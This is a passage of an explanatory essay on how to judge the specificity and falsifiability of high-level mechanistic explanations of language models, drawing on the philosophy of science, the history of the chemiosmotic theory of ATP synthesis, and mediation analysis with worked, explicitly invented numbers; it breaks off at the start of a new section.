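# Specificity and falsifiability of high-level mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

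## What a high-level mechanistic explanation of a language model claims

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A high-level mechanistic explanation describes the internal causal process behind one of the network's behaviours, in terms more abstract than individual weights (numbers set during training) and activations (numbers the network computes from the weights and each new input). An example is "The model first works out the state, then names its capital". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations and hope to use them to predict, monitor and repair systems that nobody programmed by hand.

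Such an explanation can be precise or nearly empty, and it is often hard to tell which from the wording alone. The more possible results an explanation rules out, the more specific it is. It is falsifiable if its proponents name, before the test, a possible result that would count against it. As it stands, the sentence about the state and its capital falls short on both counts, because it leaves open where in the network the state appears, which questions the account holds for, and what should happen if someone interfered with the process halfway.

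### From text to a next-token distribution

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that may have thousands of entries, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers containing attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at a single position.

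None of these components overwrites the vector at a position. Each takes the vector as input, computes a new one, and adds the result to the old. The running total is the residual stream, and researchers speak of components "reading from" it and "writing to" it, a picture for which the usual reference is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An attention head can read the stream at its own position and at all earlier ones, while an MLP layer reads only its own, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. If one leaves aside a rescaling step, the stream at any layer is a plain sum of the embedding and everything that components have written so far, the form in which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it:

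h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the embedding with its position information, a(k) is the vector that the attention heads of layer k add, and m(k) is the vector that the MLP of layer k adds.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 2 for "Sacramento". The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 7, so the probability of "Austin" is 148/176, or 84 per cent. If one MLP layer contributed 2.5 of the 5 points, removing that contribution and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the probability of "Austin" to about 31 per cent, behind "Houston". In a real network, the removal would also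 change the outputs of later layers, because they read the altered stream.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A neuron, a single number inside an MLP layer, is a poor unit for an explanation because most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept across many of them, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in activation space, that they take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. How far the activation vector extends along the direction measures how strongly the feature is active.

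The word "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property in the world. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two with the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". "The model has a Texas feature" could mean that some direction tracks Texas, or that the model represents Texas, wherever and however it does so. Experimenters can intervene only on the vehicle, so in what follows "feature" means the vehicle.

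*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses "circuit" to mean the path through a network's components that computes some behaviour, but acknowledges that the term is now used more loosely than it was. In newer work, the parts of a circuit are often features instead of whole attention heads or MLP layers.

To find out what a part of a model does, researchers intervene on it by setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. An ablation removes the part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. An interchange intervention replaces an internal quantity in one run with the value it took in a run on another input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to copying and pasting mental states.

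### Four statements about one behaviour

When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a competent language model will answer "Austin". People then make several different claims about the model, often together, and evidence that supports one claim may not support another.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the behaviour | The model completes the question with "Austin". | It completes the question with something else. |
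| Correlation with internal activity | One can read "Texas" off the activations in the middle layers whenever the prompt mentions a Texan city. | On new prompts the readout does no better than chance. |
| Causal claim about one component | Ablating the Texas feature lowers the probability of "Austin". | The probability stays where it was. |
| Account of the whole process | The network derives Texas from Dallas, combines Texas with the request for a capital, and so arrives at "Austin". | Putting another state in place of Texas fails to produce that state's capital. |

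Activations carry plenty of information that no later component uses, so a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) can recover a property almost perfectly without showing that the model uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activation represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property (high mutual information), which is the only criterion a successful probe meets. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance on the task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that patching in the activations from an input that has the property predictably makes the model treat the present input as though it had the property too.

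People less often notice the step from a claim about one component to a claim about the whole process. Suppose that ablating the Texas feature lowers the probability of "Austin". The two-step explanation predicts this, but so does one in which the network has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin and the Texas feature merely makes all Texan place names somewhat more likely. The ablation shows that the feature matters, but not what role it plays. A model can also use both routes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the two-step route alongside a shortcut in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone who claims that the model works out the state should therefore say whether that is the only route, the main one, or one among several.

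### Why the weights are not enough

The owner of a neural network can read every weight, record every activation, repeat any run exactly and change any number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell. The owner can also explain any output completely, in a sense, by listing every multiplication and addition that produced it. For the Dallas question, that list would be a formal proof that the input yields the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it is neither concise nor illuminating.

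A full list of what the network computes on the Dallas prompt is true and omits nothing, but it covers only that input. If the prompt mentions Oakland instead, one has to run the network again and write out a new list. The explanation "it works out the state, then names the capital" is far shorter and, if correct, predicts that the network will answer "Sacramento". It also predicts the effects of interventions that nobody has yet tried. The abstract account is useful only if these predictions hold.

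The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers its physical realisation, which for a language model means matrix multiplications on accelerator chips. Nearly everything about the implementation is already known, and high-level explanations concern the levels above it. How much detail they need depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. Williams and colleagues also argue that no single level is uniquely "mechanistic". In biology, a neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, "Dallas leads to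 Texas" may be one step in a high-level account and a whole circuit in a finer one.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Each condition rules out specific kinds of explanation.

A model-level explanation covers the network itself, which turns an input into a probability distribution, but not the surrounding software that samples from the distribution, calls tools or searches the web. If a chatbot writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it replies "Austin", an explanation that quotes this sentence describes the whole system, not just the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this restriction is a limitation, because people interact with whole systems, and an explanation of the network alone may explain little when the surrounding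 software does much of the processing.

An ontic explanation refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation puts causes in the right order, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. For high-level explanations this is the most contentious of the four conditions, since nobody observes a "Texas" variable directly. Researchers posit it, much as physicists once posited subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend such posits by their success. They argue that if an account correctly predicts the activations layer after layer, and the activations pass the three tests for representation, it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be wrong. They also hold that each model has a unique internal explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition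 and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. On either view, two accounts that predict opposite results for the same intervention cannot both be right, so the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law but doesn't explain how a rod lengthens, whereas "the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart" gives a mechanism. Stating a part's purpose doesn't give a mechanism, and neither does citing a correlation, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales. Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly every explanation in the field. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A workable standard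 allows an explanation to treat a step as a single unit, provided that interventions support the causal link and the proponent says what the explanation leaves out.

An explanation can be faithful to a network in two senses. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term, to the extent that its intermediate states also match the network's intermediate activations over the inputs in question. A lookup table from cities to state capitals could reproduce every answer of a model that works out the state first, but it would be a false account of how the model reaches those answers.

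### Falsifiability, and what a test takes for granted

The remaining condition, that an explanation be falsifiable, comes from Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in the 1930s, Popper argued that no number of favourable observations proves a general claim, but a single contrary one contradicts it. He concluded that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He added that a theory has more content the more observations it rules out, so a theory compatible with every possible observation tells us nothing about the world, however well it seems to fit.

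In the Dallas case, suppose that a researcher replaces whatever represents Texas with whatever represents California, and that only the fifty state capitals count as possible answers. The prediction "the answer will change" rules out only Austin, while "the answer will be Sacramento" rules out forty-nine capitals. If the answer is Sacramento, both predictions are correct, but the second was at much greater risk of being wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, puts this idea in probabilistic form. It defines the precision of an explanation as the log-probability the explanation assigns to the data, on average, if the explanation is true. An explanation that spreads probability over many outcomes has low precision.

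A failed prediction is less decisive than Popper's asymmetry implies. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument from physics to knowledge in general. A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A, such as that the measuring instrument works. If O does not occur, at least one of H and A is false, but logic does not determine which.

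Interpretability experiments rely on many auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a researcher replaces the Texas features with California features and the model still answers "Austin". The two-step account may be wrong, or the researcher may have found only part of what represents Texas or injected the California features too weakly. The problem could also lie in the tool used to find the features. A popular one, the sparse autoencoder, describes activations as combinations of a few active features, so using it assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to build a more legible "replacement model". In their tests on an 18-layer model, the largest replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat findings from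 such a replacement as hypotheses about the original network and test them there.

Such an explanation can still be refuted, but after each failure a determined defender can blame the tool or restrict the claim to fewer prompts. As a remedy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the physicist David Deutsch's preference for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust them to fit contrary data. Their formal version scores an explanation by the log-probability it gives to the observations minus its complexity, so a patch that adds more complexity than fit lowers the score. A simpler safeguard is to settle the auxiliary assumptions in advance. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of perturbing them.

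### Questions for a judge

Someone who has to assess a high-level explanation can take the questions in a fixed order, because each depends on the answers before it.

1. Which behaviour does the explanation cover? It may hold for one prompt, for all questions about American state capitals, or for every question that needs an intermediate fact. Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and they do not guarantee them elsewhere.

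2. What kind of claim is it? A correlation that its author words as a process ("the model thinks of Texas") is still a correlation. If the claim is causal, the judge needs to know whether it concerns one component or the whole route from question to answer.

3. What does it rule out? The proponent should be able to name a result that would be embarrassing. If every outcome of the swap from Texas to California would have suited the account, the swap cannot support it.

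4. What test could produce the forbidden result, and on which auxiliary assumptions does that test rely? The judge should ask for independent evidence for those assumptions, such as a check that the intervention really changed the state and nothing else.

5. Which rivals remain? A passed test supports an explanation only against alternatives that predicted something different. The danger is real. Wilson Wu and colleagues, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, noticed that two research teams had studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at what looked like valid explanations of the same model, although the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

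## Mediating processes and coupled stages

"The model first works out the state, then names its capital" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the word "Dallas" affects the answer through something inside the network that represents Texas. It could also mean that the network has one process that finds states and another that names capitals, that either could run alone, and that on this prompt the first passes its output to the second. Someone could accept either reading and reject the other, and different experiments would refute them. Biochemists faced the same ambiguity when they tried to explain how cells make the molecule ATP. Their case is useful to study because the experiments are easy to follow and the main dispute is over.

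### How respiration drives ATP synthesis

ATP (adenosine triphosphate) powers most of the work that a cell does. Cells make it by joining a phosphate group to ADP (adenosine diphosphate), which takes energy. In animals, most of this energy comes from respiration. A series of proteins in the inner membrane of the mitochondria, called the respiratory chain, passes electrons from food molecules to oxygen. In plants, light drives a similar chain in membranes inside the chloroplasts. In his Nobel lecture, *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* (1978), the biochemist Peter Mitchell estimated that oxygen-breathing organisms get some 95 per cent of their energy from this kind of ATP synthesis.

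By the early 1950s biochemists knew that electron transport powers ATP synthesis, but not how the energy gets from one to the other. They had a possible model in glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, in which one enzyme oxidises a fragment of the sugar and attaches a phosphate group to it, and another passes that phosphate to ADP. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that the respiratory chain likewise makes an energy-rich compound at several points along its length, and that its breakdown drives ATP synthesis. Laboratories searched for the compound for two decades. Mitchell, who was a party to the dispute, wrote of the "smouldering conceptual remains of numerous exploded energy-rich chemical intermediates", but a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Harnessing the Proton-Motive Force to Synthesize ATP*, also states that compelling evidence for such a mechanism never appeared.

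Mitchell published a different answer, the chemiosmotic hypothesis, in 1961. As electrons pass along the chain, the chain moves protons (hydrogen ions) from one side of the membrane to the other. The membrane hardly lets protons through, so they build up on one side. They flow back through the enzyme ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP by joining phosphate to ADP. The difference in protons across the membrane, called the proton gradient, is the only connection between the chain and the enzyme, and no energy-rich compound travels from one to the other.

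The gradient has two parts, because protons on the two sides differ in concentration and also carry electric charge. Mitchell combined the parts into one quantity, measured in millivolts:

Δp = Δψ − Z × ΔpH

Here Δψ is the voltage across the membrane, ΔpH is the difference in pH measured in the same direction, and Z is about 60 millivolts at 25 °C, so a difference of one pH unit is equivalent to about 60 millivolts. In 1961 Mitchell assumed that one proton crosses for each molecule of ATP, and calculated that the cell would need about 420 millivolts, or seven pH units, to keep ATP and ADP in equal amounts. If n protons cross per ATP, the requirement falls to 420/n millivolts, which is 210 millivolts for two protons.

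There were other proposals too. *Contrasting Approaches to a Biological Problem* (2013), a history of the period, counts four very different hypotheses. Paul Boyer suggested that the respiratory proteins pass energy on by changing shape. R. J. P. Williams, like Mitchell, gave protons the central role, but as a local intermediate away from water, whereas Mitchell had them flow between two watery compartments.

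### Experiments on the gradient

Chemicals called uncouplers, such as dinitrophenol, stop ATP synthesis while respiration continues. Those who believed in an energy-rich compound could say that uncouplers destroy it, but they then had to explain why chemicals with nothing obvious in common all do so, and why physical damage to the membrane has the same effect. On Mitchell's account, uncouplers discharge the gradient by carrying protons through the membrane, and damaged membranes leak protons, which also discharges it. This explained the facts well, but biochemists already knew them in 1961, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

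If, as the account holds, respiration slows because it has to push protons against a gradient, uncouplers should speed it up even where there is no ATP synthesis to interrupt. Hinkle, Kim and Racker (1972), in *Ion transport and respiratory control in vesicles formed from cytochrome oxidase*, made vesicles (tiny closed bubbles of membrane) from fatty molecules and cytochrome oxidase, the last protein complex of the respiratory chain. The vesicles had no ATP synthase. With ascorbate as the source of electrons, uncouplers and other ion carriers made respiration three to five times faster. A determined opponent could still suppose that cytochrome oxidase makes the energy-rich compound by itself, and that uncouplers destroy it there.

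Experimenters can also supply the gradient by hand while the electron chain is idle, as Jagendorf and Uribe (1966) had already done in *ATP formation caused by acid-base transition of spinach chloroplasts*. According to Huskey (1999), *Photophosphorylation is Chemisomotic*, they worked in the dark so that light could not drive the chain. They kept chloroplasts in a bath at pH 4, then raised the pH to 8 in the presence of ADP and phosphate and allowed 15 seconds for ATP to form. The membrane compartments inside the chloroplasts were still acid when their surroundings had become alkaline, and the chloroplasts made ATP. A difference of four pH units is a ten-thousandfold difference in proton concentration, or about 240 millivolts by Mitchell's formula. The ATP came in a burst as the gradient disappeared, according to Macmillan's *A Proton Gradient across the Thylakoid Membrane Drives ATP Synthesis*.

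The experiment showed that a gradient can drive ATP synthesis without light, but not that light normally drives synthesis through a gradient. A defender of the chemical hypothesis could suppose that the electron chain makes an energy-rich compound that normally drives synthesis directly, that some of the compound's energy leaks into a gradient as a side effect, and that the acid bath only reversed this side reaction.

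In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius removed the respiratory chain from the system. They built vesicles that contained ATP synthase and bacteriorhodopsin, a light-driven proton pump from a salt-loving microbe. The vesicles made ATP in the light and none in the dark. Macmillan's *Testing the chemiosmotic hypothesis* concludes that a membrane, a proton gradient and ATP synthase are enough to make ATP. It adds that the synthase even sat the opposite way round from its position in a mitochondrion. Bacteriorhodopsin takes no part in respiration, so no compound made by the respiratory chain could have supplied the energy. The synthase also could not have been in direct contact with the chain's proteins, since they were absent.

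Later researchers replaced the pump as well. *Light-driven production of ATP catalysed by F0F1-ATP synthase* (1998) describes an artificial membrane in which a light-driven proton-pumping cycle powered the enzyme. Uncouplers and inhibitors affected its ATP production, as expected if the energy passed through a gradient and then through the enzyme.

All but the last of these experiments took place before anyone knew the detailed structure of ATP synthase. John Walker's group published the first atomic structure of its catalytic part in 1994, 33 years after Mitchell's proposal and 28 years after the acid bath experiment. Mitchell himself separated the question of what the system does, which he called physiological, from the biochemical question of how its parts do it, and in 1978 he claimed general acceptance only for his answer to the first. He favoured a mechanism in which protons take a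 direct part in the chemistry inside the enzyme, and he strongly opposed the ideas from Boyer that led to the present account, in which part of the enzyme rotates. Although Mitchell was wrong about these details, his high-level explanation of what the enzyme does was testable and correct.

The explanation was testable because Mitchell had stated what it required. He set out four postulates, which he wanted experimenters to falsify if they could:

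1. ATP synthase moves protons across the membrane in a fixed ratio to the ATP it makes or splits.
2. The electron chain also moves protons in a fixed ratio to the electrons it carries, and in the same direction as the synthase does when it runs backwards and splits ATP.
3. Other carriers in the membrane exchange dissolved substances for protons or hydroxyl ions, which keeps the compartment from swelling and lets raw materials through.
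4. The membrane forms a closed compartment and hardly lets protons or hydroxyl ions leak.

Early experiments showed that he had the wrong direction for the protons and the wrong ratios. He revised both and insisted that the principle stood. The principle could still be refuted, because it required the chain to pump protons in the same direction as the synthase does when splitting ATP. If the chain had pumped them outwards and the synthase inwards, the flow created by respiration would have driven the synthase to split ATP instead of making it. The hypothesis survived because both directions were reversed together.

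### Two claims, four interventions

A *mediating process* is an intermediate step through which a cause produces its effect, so holding that step fixed blocks the effect. *Coupled stages* are two processes that can each run separately but are linked, so one drives or limits the other while the link holds.

Mediation and coupling do not imply each other. When someone presses a doorbell, the current in the wire mediates the button's effect on the bell, but the press and the bell are not coupled, because the press would not continue on its own if someone cut the wire. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam are coupled, because each keeps time on its own and their small vibrations can pull them into step, but neither clock makes the other tick.

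The table compares what the claims predict under four interventions if the intermediate carries the whole effect. "First stage" refers to the driving process.

| Intervention | Mediating process | Coupled stages | Respiration and ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the intermediate fixed | Changing the cause no longer changes the effect. | Each stage runs as the fixed value allows, and neither responds to the other. | Prediction: at a constant gradient, faster respiration yields no extra ATP. |
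| Cut the link | The cause loses its effect. The claim says nothing about what happens upstream. | The first stage continues, and speeds up if the link was holding it back. The second stops unless something else drives it. | Uncouplers stop ATP synthesis, and respiration continues. |
| Drive the second stage directly | Setting the intermediate produces the effect even without the usual cause. | The second stage runs while the first is idle or absent. | Chloroplasts make ATP in the dark after an acid bath. |
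| Block the second stage | The intermediate still responds to the cause, but the effect does not follow. | The first stage can still run. If the link also acts backwards, the first stage slows until someone cuts the link. | Triphenyltin stops ATP synthesis and slows electron transport, except where an uncoupler is present. |

Holding an intermediate fixed is different from cutting the link. If an experimenter could hold the gradient at 200 millivolts, ATP synthesis would continue at a steady rate regardless of respiration. A large dose of an uncoupler holds the gradient near zero, which both fixes the intermediate and cuts the link, so the experimenter learns only what happens at that value.

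*Inhibition by triphenyltin chloride of a tightly-bound membrane component involved in photophosphorylation* (1976) provides evidence on blocking the second stage. At concentrations below one micromole per litre, this tin compound stopped spinach chloroplasts from making ATP and inhibited the electron transport that normally accompanies ATP synthesis. The electron chain itself still worked, since the compound had no effect on electron transport when an uncoupler was present, or on the slow transport that occurs without phosphate. The chain slowed because protons could no longer leave through the synthase, and it recovered when an uncoupler gave them another way out. A claim of mediation alone, which says only that respiration or light affects ATP through the gradient, gives no reason to expect that blocking ATP synthesis would also slow the electron transport that drives it.

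Mitchell's explanation claims both a mediating process, the proton gradient, and coupled stages, electron transport and ATP synthesis. Slater proposed a different mediator, an energy-rich compound. Destroying either mediator would stop ATP synthesis and leave respiration running, so the basic observation about uncouplers could not decide between the two explanations. They differed decisively in how far the stages could be separated. On Slater's chemical hypothesis, the proteins of the electron transport chain helped make the compound, so the enzyme that synthesizes ATP depended on their particular chemistry, whereas on Mitchell's, anything that moved protons could drive the enzyme. The experiments with the acid bath and with vesicles containing bacteriorhodopsin tested that difference.

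Mitchell reported that research also became much faster once laboratories studied the complexes one by one, as separate systems, instead of as a single "phosphorylating respiratory chain".

A reader can look for the same difference in the wording of an abstract explanation. "X affects Y through Z" describes a mediating process, which raises the question of whether Z carries the whole effect. "X drives Y", "X and Y work together" and "first X, then Y" often suggest coupled stages, and the reader should then ask whether anyone has run either stage without the other. If nobody has, the stages may only be a convenient way to divide up a single process.

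### Silencing one side or both

Coupled processes need not come one after the other. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, retell an experiment of 2016 by Li and colleagues on how mice plan movements. A mouse had to wait before it responded. During the delay, neurons in a frontal region called the anterior lateral motor cortex were active in a pattern that predicted the coming movement. The pattern appeared in both hemispheres, and three kinds of organisation could have produced it:

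- Each hemisphere could have maintained its activity through its own local connections.
- The hemispheres could have kept redundant copies, so that the loss of one did not matter.
- Each hemisphere could have needed the other in order to maintain the activity at all.

After the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the original pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

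The two results together fit a mixed organisation, which Hu and colleagues describe as selectively coupled and partially redundant modules. Either hemisphere can maintain the plan, and the link lets an undisturbed hemisphere restore a disturbed one. If the hemispheres had depended on each other at every moment, silencing one should have made both lose the pattern. If they had been entirely independent, one side should have recovered equally well whether or not the other was also silenced.

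Both interventions were necessary. An experimenter who silenced only one hemisphere and checked only the end of the delay might have concluded that this hemisphere had no role. Silencing both would have shown that the region matters, but not whether one hemisphere is enough. Hu and colleagues draw a general procedure from this case. Once researchers have a candidate role for each component, they should ask which dependencies between the roles would have to hold, then disturb particular inputs, outputs or paths and measure the intermediate quantities that should change.

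The mouse case also shows why the survival of a behaviour is a poor test of whether a process contributes to it. A backup can preserve the behaviour while the process that normally supports it is disrupted. Distinguishing this from a process that doesn't contribute requires measuring the disrupted process itself and then removing the backup as well.

### Mechanisms, pathways and cascades

Biologists use more than one word for a causal process, and each word leads readers to expect something different. In *Explanation in Biology* (2024), the philosopher Lauren Ross distinguishes mechanisms, pathways and cascades by their structure and by how scientists study them. Some philosophers call all three mechanisms. Ross objects that "mechanism" then just means "causal system", and saying that a mechanism explains something only amounts to saying that its causes explain it. She adds that the distinctions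 matter more than the label.

In her narrow sense, a *mechanism* consists of lower-level parts that interact to produce a behaviour of the whole. A mechanical watch is the standard everyday example. A description of a mechanism is detailed and uses verbs such as "opens", "splices" and "binds" to explain how each part acts on the next. Scientists usually choose one behaviour and then take the system apart to find which parts produce it.

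A *pathway* is a sequence of causal steps along which something flows, such as blood through vessels or energy through a food web. Describing a pathway shows what leads to what but leaves out how each step happens. Scientists often study pathways by adding a dye or a radioactive tracer at one point and following it. Tracing doesn't work for the watch, because no material passes from gear to gear.

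A *cascade* begins with a trigger, grows at each step and is hard to stop once started. In blood clotting, an injury sets off a series of enzymes, each of which activates a larger amount of the next. These gains multiply, so if each unit of an enzyme activates ten of the next, one unit leads to a hundred after two steps. Scientists often study cascades by changing the trigger and watching what follows, and they recommend intervening early to stop one.

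Carl Craver and Lindley Darden regard pathways as incomplete explanations and warn against the "vice of chainology", a fascination with the nodes in a chain at the expense of how they work. Ross replies that pathways often have explanatory value because they omit this detail. Nearly all species break down glucose in the same ten steps, but the enzymes behind a given step can differ, so an explanation of what the species have in common has to leave the enzymes out. A pathway map also provides information that a single mechanism does not, such as which places a toxin can reach from a given starting point and which route is shortest.

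The ATP case partly supports Ross. Mitchell's 1961 account described what was connected to what and left the inside of the enzyme largely to conjecture, yet experimenters could use it to decide where to intervene and what to expect. Craver and Darden are right, however, that such an account leaves a question unanswered, because the proton circuit, though successful, did not explain how ATP synthase uses the flow.

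"First the state, then the capital" is closest to a pathway explanation. It gives the order of the steps but omits the attention heads and MLP layers that carry them out. That is enough detail for asking whether the route exists, but not for repairing one of the steps. The explanation also requires the first step to affect the second. Reading "Texas" off an earlier layer and "Austin" off a later one does not show this, because the network could compute both independently from "Dallas" and finish "Texas" sooner.

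Someone who says that one wrong word early in an answer "snowballs" into a page of errors is making a cascade claim. Besides a causal chain, this claim predicts that the errors grow from step to step, and that correcting the first word should help far more than correcting a word near the end. If an early and a late correction worked equally well, the answer might still contain a causal chain, but "snowball" would be the wrong description of it.

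### Total, direct and indirect effects

In a neural network, we can measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) starts from an interventionist definition of causation, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. If the state "Texas" carries the entire influence of the city "Dallas" on the answer, then changing the city while holding the state fixed should not change the answer. Relative to the three variables city, state and capital, the city would be a cause of the answer but not a direct one.

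Suppose that a model receives the question about Dallas and the same question about Oakland, and that a researcher has located an intermediate that seems to stand for the state. Write P(i, s) for the probability of "Austin" when the input is prompt i and the intermediate has the value that it takes on prompt s. D stands for the Dallas prompt and O for the Oakland prompt. P(D, D) and P(O, O) are ordinary runs. The other two combinations require an interchange intervention. The following numbers are invented:

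| Input | Intermediate from Dallas | Intermediate from Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Oakland prompt | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Three differences summarise these runs:

- Total effect: P(D, D) − P(O, O) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. This is the effect of changing the prompt and letting everything else follow.
- Indirect effect: P(D, D) − P(D, O) = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The prompt remains the same, and only the intermediate changes.
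- Direct effect: P(D, D) − P(O, D) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The prompt changes, and the intermediate keeps its Dallas value.

In this example the intermediate accounts for most of the effect. The remaining 0.10 means that the representation of Texas, as the researcher located it, is not the only route, but we cannot tell from this figure what the other route is. The network might have a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, or the researcher might have missed part of the representation of Texas, and that part still changes with the prompt. "Direct" means only that the influence bypasses the chosen intermediate, and it may still pass through many other steps.

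The indirect and direct effects here happen to add up to the total, 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. In general they don't, because the effect of the intermediate can depend on the rest of the input. The discrepancy is

indirect + direct − total = P(D, D) + P(O, O) − P(D, O) − P(O, D)

which is zero only if swapping the intermediate makes the same difference on both prompts. Two more sets of invented numbers show how far off the sum can be, with ordinary runs of 0.90 and 0.05 as before.

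Suppose first that either route is enough to produce "Austin", so that both mixed runs give 0.85. The indirect and direct effects are then only 0.05 each, although the total effect is 0.85. A researcher who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the state hardly matters, because the other route can produce the answer without it. Suppose instead that the answer needs both routes, and that both mixed runs give 0.10. Each effect is then 0.80, and they sum to 1.60, almost twice the total. The two effects can't be reported as shares of the total, since each would account for 94 per cent of it.

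One can obtain parts that always add up by measuring the direct effect with the intermediate at its Oakland value:

total = [P(D, D) − P(D, O)] + [P(D, O) − P(O, O)]

In the original example, this again gives 0.75 + 0.10. Where either route alone is enough, it gives 0.05 + 0.80, so the direct effect is 0.05 with the intermediate at its Dallas value and 0.80 with it at its Oakland value. Both figures are correct, but they measure the direct effect under different conditions, so a report that someone "held the intermediate fixed" is incomplete unless it gives the value.

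The results also depend on the scale. A network adds up scores and turns them into probabilities only at the end, so researchers may prefer to measure effects in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale the original numbers give a total effect of 5.14, an indirect effect of 3.93 and a direct effect of 0.81. The indirect and direct effects sum to 4.74, so the effects are not quite additive in log-odds, although they are in probabilities. An author who says that a process carries "most" of an effect should name the scale, and preferably report all four runs so that readers can calculate the effects themselves.

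### Stages in the Dallas example

A large indirect effect supports the claim that the state mediates the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a state-finder and a capital-namer. If the network had learned a separate chain for each city, each with its own internal code for the state, swapping the intermediate could still change the answer. But there would be no general process for naming capitals that other parts of the network could use.

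The interventions from the ATP case suggest how to look for such a process. Running the Oakland prompt with the Dallas intermediate roughly corresponds to the acid bath, because the researcher supplies the state by hand and checks whether the capital follows. The counterpart of bacteriorhodopsin would be a state from a different source, such as the intermediate from a prompt that mentions Houston, a Texan river or Texas itself, inserted into the Oakland prompt. If all of these intermediates produce "Austin", the second stage doesn't depend on how the network arrived at Texas. If only intermediates from Dallas work, the claim of a separate capital-namer is doubtful, even though the indirect effect on the original pair of prompts is unchanged.

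The first stage needs a similar check. If the network has a process that finds states, the model should also use its output to answer other questions, such as which state Dallas is in or who governs that state. Preventing later layers from using the Texas representation should stop the model from answering "Austin" but leave the representation intact. The block would not disturb the earlier stage as triphenyltin slows electron transport, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a single pass. If the Texas representation changed at a layer before the block, the researcher should suspect a fault in the intervention.

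## Making an abstract explanation specific

An explanation is abstract if it leaves out detail, and vague if it doesn't specify which results it allows. Mitchell's account of ATP synthesis left the inside of ATP synthase largely to conjecture, but experiments could still have refuted it. Many explanations of neural networks omit no more detail than his did, yet are compatible with almost any result. "The model tracks whether the subject is plural" is both abstract and vague, and it can be made more specific without adding much detail.

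### Schemas, sketches and filler words

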